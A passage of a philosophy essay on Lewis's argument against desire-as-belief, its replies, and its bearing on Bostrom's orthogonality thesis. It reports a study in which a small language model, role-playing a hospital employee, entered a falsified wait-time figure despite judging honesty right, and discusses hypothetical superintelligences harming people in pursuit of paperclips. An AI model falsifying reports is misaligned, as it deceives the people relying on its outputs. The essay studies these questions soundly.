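Bradley and List call the version of desire as belief that covers only fully specific factual propositions the least objectionable, and they accept that desire and belief may differ for other propositions. Hiring committees, however, vote only on less specific propositions, such as that Meane will be hired. An anti-Humean can still calculate the desirability of hiring Meane by averaging your credences that the specific outcomes would be good, but that average is not your credence in any one proposition.

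### A good-proposition that varies

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but propose that Å can vary with the agent's state of mind. In the original Meane example, hearing "A or Å" left the desirability of hiring Meane at ½ but raised your credence in Å to ⅔. On their proposal, "it would be good to hire Meane" may express a different proposition after you hear this, one in which your credence is ½.

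Lewis had considered this move and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory", since some proposition will usually fit. In the Meane example, finding one is slightly harder, because three equally likely combinations remain and no proposition built from them has a credence of ½. (Hájek and Pettit note that a desire can fall into a gap of this kind.) But the proposition that a certain fair coin will land heads would fit, though it has nothing to do with whether hiring Meane would be good.

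Hájek and Pettit reply that some theories of ethics supply an independent reason for Å to vary. According to the view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls a thing good is saying that they approve of it. "This is good" then has different truth conditions for different speakers, as "I am hungry" does. Many philosophers also hold that the right option is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences. If so, what it takes for an option to be right changes as those credences change.

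These theories evade Lewis's proof, but they don't make desire match belief. Suppose hiring Meane has an expected goodness of 0.65 and hiring Neiss 0.6. If you know your own opinions, your credence that hiring Meane is right is 1 and your credence that hiring Neiss is right is 0, yet your desires for the two are nearly equal. Subjectivism has the same difficulty, because you can be quite sure that you approve of something only mildly.

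The theory also has trouble explaining disagreement, a problem Lewis had raised against a similar theory of conditionals. If I say that hiring Meane is good and you deny it, we may each be correctly reporting our own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that someone has gone wrong, and so have a reason to keep talking. This won't satisfy someone who believes in objective goodness, since on her view we can't both be right about Meane.

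The anti-Humean can more easily accept Bradley and Stefánsson's way of varying the content. They measure goodness from the neutral point set by the agent's expectations, so which worlds are "good to degree 3" changes as the agent learns, much as which days are "warmer than expected" depends on the forecast. The ranking of the worlds stays the same, and it can be as objective as the anti-Humean likes.

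### Campbell and conditional probability

Campbell leaves Invariance alone and argues that the thesis itself guarantees Independence. Let H be the proposition that things are good. It is trivially true that it would be good for things to be good, so by the thesis V(H) is 1, and for similar reasons V(not-H) is 0. Since desirability is an average, V(A) must then be P(H given A). But by the thesis V(A) is also P(Å), and so

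P(Å) = P(H given A).

Campbell concludes that your credence in Å is really a credence conditional on A, so conditioning on A again does not change it. On this view, Lewis was wrong to picture A and Å as separate regions that learning can enlarge or shrink independently.

The difficulty is that Å has to be a proposition. In 1976 Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. He was attacking the idea that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A, but the argument applies here too. Suppose that Campbell's equation holds whatever you learn. If you learn H, the right-hand side becomes 1, so you must be certain of Å given H. If you learn not-H, it becomes 0, so you must be certain that Å is false given not-H. Your credence in Å is therefore the same as your credence in H, and the equation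 becomes

P(H) = P(H given A)

for any A that you think could be true whether or not things are good. You would have to be just as confident that things are good on the supposition that your friends have drowned as on the supposition that they are safe.

Campbell anticipates this and replies, correctly, that it is a different argument from the one Lewis gave against desire as belief. But it is still an argument against desire as belief, and Campbell's own derivation provides its main premise. He also says, correctly, that the 1976 results are controversial. Hájek adds a new result of the same kind in *Triviality Pursuit*, while Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024), in *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals*, object that one of Hájek's arguments counts too many changes of mind as rational updates. But if defenders of desire as belief may restrict what people can rationally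 learn, they can use that restriction directly against Lewis's original proof and don't need Campbell's argument.

### Ann and Bob

These disputes all concern what happens when an agent learns something, but Bradley and Stefánsson also have a counterexample in which nobody learns anything. In it, you are sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain, say 95%, that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only one. By the thesis, your credence that saving both would be good should then be about 190%.

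A defender could say that you ought to be less confident that saving Ann would be good. But for another outcome to have twice the value, your credence could be at most ½. With six friends in the water, it could be at most about 1/6, so you would be no more confident that saving a particular friend would be good than that a die will land on six.

Alternatively, the defender could say that saving both is only slightly more desirable than saving one. If your credence that saving Ann would be good were 0.9, and your credence that saving both would be good were 0.95, the second rescue would add about 5% to the value of the first. Yet with Ann safely on board, most people would risk a great deal to reach Bob.

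The defender also cannot dismiss "twice as desirable" as meaningless. On the scale the thesis imposes, it means you would be indifferent between saving one friend for certain and a fifty-fifty gamble between saving both and saving neither, and there is nothing irrational about that indifference.

The example works equally well if causal expected utility measures desire. The problem is that the thesis treats goodness as all-or-nothing, which is harmless in Lewis's proof but makes the thesis implausible. If goodness comes in degrees, you can be almost certain both that saving Ann would be good to degree 1 and that saving both would be good to degree 2.

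### Links that survive

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced Lewis's equation with

V(A) = P(Å given A).

On Price's view, you desire something to the extent that you would believe it good on the supposition that it is true. In the original Meane example, his equation holds at the start and after either piece of news, because both sides of the equation depend only on possibilities in which A is true.

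Lewis replied that this is desire by necessity in disguise. Take the complete possibilities one at a time. By Price's equation, each has a desirability of 1 if it is good according to the hypothesis built into it, and 0 if not. Let G be the proposition that one of the good ones is actual. Averaging over the possibilities in A then gives

V(A) = P(G given A).

If Å is the same proposition for every rational agent, then G is too. Campbell thinks Price could avoid this by letting Å differ between agents, so that each agent has their own G. Two rational people with the same credences could then want different things, even though each person's desires would still follow from their beliefs.

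Lewis's proof cannot be used to refute desire by necessity. The thesis amounts to Jeffrey's formula with a value of 1 for every complete possibility in G and 0 for every other. When the agent learns something, her credences change and her desires change with them according to the formula, so no separate belief in Å has to change to match her desires. The controversial claim is that G is the same for everyone, so that rational people who agree about how likely everything is must also agree about what to want. Decision theory neither supports nor contradicts this claim.

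In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Ittay Nissan-Rozen later proved that the thesis and three other conditions he considers reasonable can hold together only in trivial cases. Since the thesis is consistent on its own, a defender can respond by rejecting one of the other three conditions.

Broome's thesis, that desire equals expected goodness, allows for degrees. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then

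V(A) = Σ i · P(Gᵢ given A).

This is Jeffrey's formula with the possibilities grouped by how good they are. Broome warns against identifying P(Gᵢ given A) with your credence in a further proposition, that A is good to degree i, because Lewis's 1976 result would then apply. (Bradley and Stefánsson think the identification is safe if the content of that proposition can vary.)

Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept Broome's formula because it leaves open what makes one world better than another. Humeans think people's desires ultimately determine this, while anti-Humeans think something else does, and that beliefs about it can produce desires without help from any earlier desire. Suppose two members of the hiring committee agree about everything Meane would do, but one cares only about philosophy and the other mainly about a peaceful department. Each can satisfy Broome's formula with their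 own ranking of the outcomes, but under desire by necessity at least one of them is irrational.

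## What the debate implies for the orthogonality thesis

If desire by necessity were true of machines as well as people, any two rational machines with the same credences would want the same things, whoever built them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis seems to conflict with this. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about counting grains of sand, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

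### Bostrom's use of Hume and Lewis

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious problem is what *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of his later book, calls the motivating belief objection. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things about what is good, and perhaps those beliefs would necessarily motivate it. A machine that set out to make paperclips would then realise that they were not worth making, and stop wanting them.

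Bostrom points out that the Humean theory, on which beliefs alone never motivate, would block this objection. In a footnote he cites three defences of the theory, including Lewis's 1988 paper, but he does not discuss its proof. He says that orthogonality could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he gives three ways this could happen.

If someone objects to the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that beliefs about goodness supply some motivation, a good reply is that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override it. This reply fails against the desire-as-belief thesis, under which those beliefs fix the whole strength of every desire, so a standing desire can't add anything. Lewis's proof therefore helps Bostrom by refuting a view that this reply couldn't answer. But the reply also fails against desire by necessity, which Lewis didn't refute.

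Alternatively, even under desire by necessity, a very intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. A machine might be brilliant at engineering but almost certain, wrongly, that the good worlds are the ones full of paperclips, in which case it would want paperclips.

Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. This may not describe many of the systems people are now building. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a range of theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents, which use language models to plan and act, to have both. But the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so one alien design would be enough to support it.

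Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly this skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Desire by necessity applies only to rational agents, so an intelligent but irrational machine could fall outside it.

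### From Lewis's proof to orthogonality

Lewis and Bostrom can both seem to be saying that thinking is one thing and wanting another. That slogan runs together three claims:

- Desires are not beliefs about the good.
- No belief rationally requires any desire.
- Intelligence does not fix final goals.

Lewis's proof supports the claim that desires are not beliefs about the good, at least when those beliefs are credences in propositions and the propositions stay the same as the agent learns.

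Even if Lewis's proof succeeds, some beliefs may still rationally require desires. Suppose desire by necessity is true, and everyone on a hiring committee choosing between Meane and Neiss is 70% confident that things would be good given that Meane is hired, and 50% confident that they would be good given that Neiss is. Rationality then requires each member to prefer hiring Meane. Lewis's proof doesn't apply to conditional credences like these, so someone can accept the whole proof and still think these credences require that preference.

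Bostrom's thesis could be true even if some beliefs rationally require desires, because agents can violate rational requirements. A machine might believe that killing people would be bad, lack the desire that rationality requires, and still be very good at making paperclips, because this irrationality wouldn't make its plans less effective.

Lewis's refutation also doesn't establish that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goals. Suppose again that desire by necessity is true, and that nothing can become highly intelligent without becoming rational and finding out which worlds are good. All highly intelligent agents would then end up with much the same goals, so the orthogonality thesis would be false even though Lewis's proof contained no mistake.

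Even if Hume were entirely right, that would not be enough to establish the orthogonality thesis, because something other than a rational requirement might connect intelligence and goals. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it could be hard to remove a machine's moral responsiveness without damaging the rest of its intelligence. A Humean could accept this, since it concerns how minds learn rather than what rationality requires.

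### Moral truths that motivate

Some people still hope that machines will discover what is good and act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about moral values.

*The domain of orthogonality*, a forum essay, uses a similar idea against Bostrom. He argues that even if moral truths motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, a machine could plan perfectly without comprehending them. The essay answers that such a machine would be bad at predicting people, because their morals guide what they do. A machine that wanted to turn everyone into paperclips would need to predict people, since they would try to stop it. It would therefore have to learn about morality, and would then feel bound by it. On this argument, a superintelligence could not have most goals whose pursuit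 would harm people. The essay allows exceptions for schemes that nobody would notice in time and for machines too powerful for resistance to make a difference.

But to predict what the hiring committee will do, you need to know whether its members *believe* that hiring Meane would be good; you don't need to believe it yourself. An anthropologist can predict that people will refuse a forbidden food without thinking it wrong to eat. The author might say that moral facts help explain what people believe, so a perfect predictor would need to know those facts too. Even so, people act on their moral opinions whether or not the opinions are true, and a machine could model the opinions directly. The essay therefore rules out much less than its author thinks.

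Dung considers a stronger premise, a form of moral internalism on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its opposite. Dung argues that even this strong version would not protect us, because it concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will conclude that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but that doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

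An anti-Humean could respond that moral understanding changes what a mind wants, not just how we should describe it. That is a substantive claim about minds, and we can look for evidence. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested whether small language models act on their own moral judgements. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If she reports 29 instead, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when playing Dana, it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 trials. It acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's checks.

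Reblitz-Richardson also compared two models that different organisations had trained further from the same starting weights. One showed the gap between judgement and action, and the other showed none that the test could detect. This suggests that the models' initial training did not determine whether they would act on their moral judgements. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

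This is only modest evidence for Bostrom. The models in Reblitz-Richardson's test could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. The gap shrank when they thought about the stakes first, so some of it may be due to haste rather than lack of motivation. An internalist could also deny that the models were making sincere judgements. The results still count against the hope that a system that can tell you what is right will therefore do it.

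### Does the definition of intelligence beg the question?

If intelligence is defined as whatever produces beliefs but not desires, then it trivially doesn't fix goals, and Bostrom has assumed what he set out to show. His own definition doesn't mention desires, but it has nearly the same effect, since someone working out the means to an end takes the end for granted. The charge of circularity is fair if Bostrom relies on the definition to show that a superb planner could have any goal.

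However, we can drop the word "intelligence" and ask whether a machine could be extremely good at predicting and planning in pursuit of paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, points out that a machine able to build structures around stars would be no less powerful if we refused to call it intelligent. Dung says that a critic of orthogonality needs to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain final goals. This seems right, and redefining "intelligence" would not show it.

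In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to argue for the orthogonality thesis without settling whether there are objective moral truths. He compares it to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but says the orthogonality thesis is narrower. He also excludes from it goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer chooses. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines an agent like it designing a machine that could exist in our world and would share the agent's goal. This step assumes that such a machine is possible, which his opponent denies.

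Armstrong's better argument is that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to deny a great deal. If no efficient machine could pursue some goal, then no training or evolution could ever produce a machine that did. A society that devoted a million years and huge resources to building one would also fail. To answer the objection that decent people would refuse to try, Armstrong supposes that a powerful being threatens to destroy them if they fail, and truthfully promises that nobody will ever use the machine. They then have every reason to try, but the thesis's opponent must still say that they can't succeed.

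Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, so he infers that a mind could do the same reasoning simply because it wanted paperclips. An opponent who says that humans plan well only because they also care about other things, such as satisfying their curiosity, would need to name an ability that depends on a particular final goal and couldn't be supported by instrumental reasons instead. Curiosity doesn't meet this requirement, because a machine that understood that research would help it make paperclips would have a reason to do research without being curious.

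In an earlier forum draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. Designers with other goals would want to prevent convergence, so it would have to happen despite their best efforts.

### What decision theory permits

Decision theory represents credences and values separately, which might seem enough to prove orthogonality. In the earlier example, hiring Meane had a desirability of 0.65 for someone who valued Meane's settling in at 0.8 and misery at 0.2. For a colleague with the same credences but those two values swapped, it would be 0.35. Both people are coherent, and they make the same predictions and respond to evidence in the same way. But if each values leaving the post empty at 0.5, only the first wants to hire Meane.

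But the standard theory would still be coherent if we added a rule that any rational person must value Meane's settling in at 0.8 and misery at 0.2. Desire by necessity adds a rule of this kind. The person who prefers misery would break the new rule but none of the old ones. As Hájek and Pettit say, the standard theory is compatible with Hume until someone adds a constraint, and the theory doesn't determine whether to add one.

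A set of credences and values can also be coherent even if no one could build a mind that has them. Jessica Taylor, in *The obliqueness thesis*, notes that exact Bayesian reasoning would take far too much computation in a complicated world. Real minds use shortcuts, and they may not have cleanly separate parts for beliefs and goals. Taylor thinks that the free choice of values in decision theory counts against the view that all goals converge as intelligence increases, but that it doesn't establish orthogonality. Her main target is Yudkowsky's strong version of the thesis, which adds that making an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. Some combinations of intelligence and goals could be much more natural than others even if nearly all of them were possible.

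Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. This is a good reason to expect them to know a lot about human values, and perhaps to share some. He also argues that a reasoner needs values to work out what is relevant, because otherwise it would have too many possibilities to consider. But those values needn't be human ones, since a paperclip maximiser could treat something as relevant if it affected the number of paperclips.

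Dung observes that engineers can already train systems to do very well on almost any reward, including one that makes a system playing a video game go round in circles forever. He leaves open whether they could produce general intelligence with as wide a range of rewards. Much of the uncertainty about orthogonality in practice depends on that question, and Lewis's proof has no bearing on it.

### Two descriptions of the same agent

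In Jeffrey's theory, even the separation between credences and values is incomplete, because the numbers are partly arbitrary, as Hájek and Pettit pointed out. Suppose an agent thinks two worlds are equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. A second set of numbers describes this agent just as well.

| | Original description | Alternative description |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the better world | ½ | ¾ |
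| Credence in the worse world | ½ | ¼ |
| Value of the better world | 1 | ⅔ |
| Value of the worse world | −1 | −2 |

In both descriptions the agent prefers the better world to the worse one, and its average value over the two is zero. To get from the original numbers to the alternative ones, we apply these formulas to every proposition A:

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + V(A)/2)

V′(A) = V(A) ÷ (1 + V(A)/2)

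The product of credence and value stays the same because we divide the value by the same factor we multiply the credence by. The ranking also stays the same, because over this range V′ always rises when V does.

The same thing happens with more complex propositions. Suppose the agent also considers a fair coin toss whose result it doesn't care about. In the original description, the proposition "either the better world is actual, or the worse one is and the coin landed heads" has a credence of ¾ and a desirability of ⅓. In the alternative description these become ⅞ and 2/7, but the proposition still ranks above a tautology and below the better world.

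An agent's preferences fix a single set of credences only if, in the agent's view, there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be.

Taylor uses a similar fact against strong orthogonality. If an agent's action won't affect which world it is in, we can double its credence in some of the worlds, rescale so that its credences add up to 1, and halve the value of every outcome in those worlds without changing which action it chooses. Taylor infers that since an agent's beliefs surely depend on its intelligence, its values probably do too. She considers this argument weaker than her argument about computation.

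It is indeed weak, because the new numbers describe the same agent with the same preferences. The agent hasn't become more intelligent, learned anything or changed its mind. If it does learn something, conditionalising either set of numbers in the table leads to the same new preferences. The formulas also can't turn a goal into its opposite. Under every permitted description, an agent that values the two worlds at −1 and 1 prefers the world that the original agent likes less. So the two agents' goals really do differ, even though the numbers are partly conventional.

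Because of the non-uniqueness, we can't be sure that two agents have the same credences and differ only in their values if all we know is how they rank propositions. We would need other evidence, such as how they explain their predictions.

Taylor has a more direct argument that intelligence affects goals. As agents learn more, they may replace the concepts in which they framed their goals. A machine that understood physics much better than we do might find that "paperclip" no longer picked out anything natural, and have no obvious way to carry over its old goal. Lewis's proof doesn't cover this kind of change, since it assumes a fixed set of possibilities with fixed values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to agents that refine their values. If intelligent agents do refine their goals, goals are less independent of intelligence than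 the word "orthogonal" implies. But two agents could refine their goals and still want different things, unless something made them refine their goals in the same direction.
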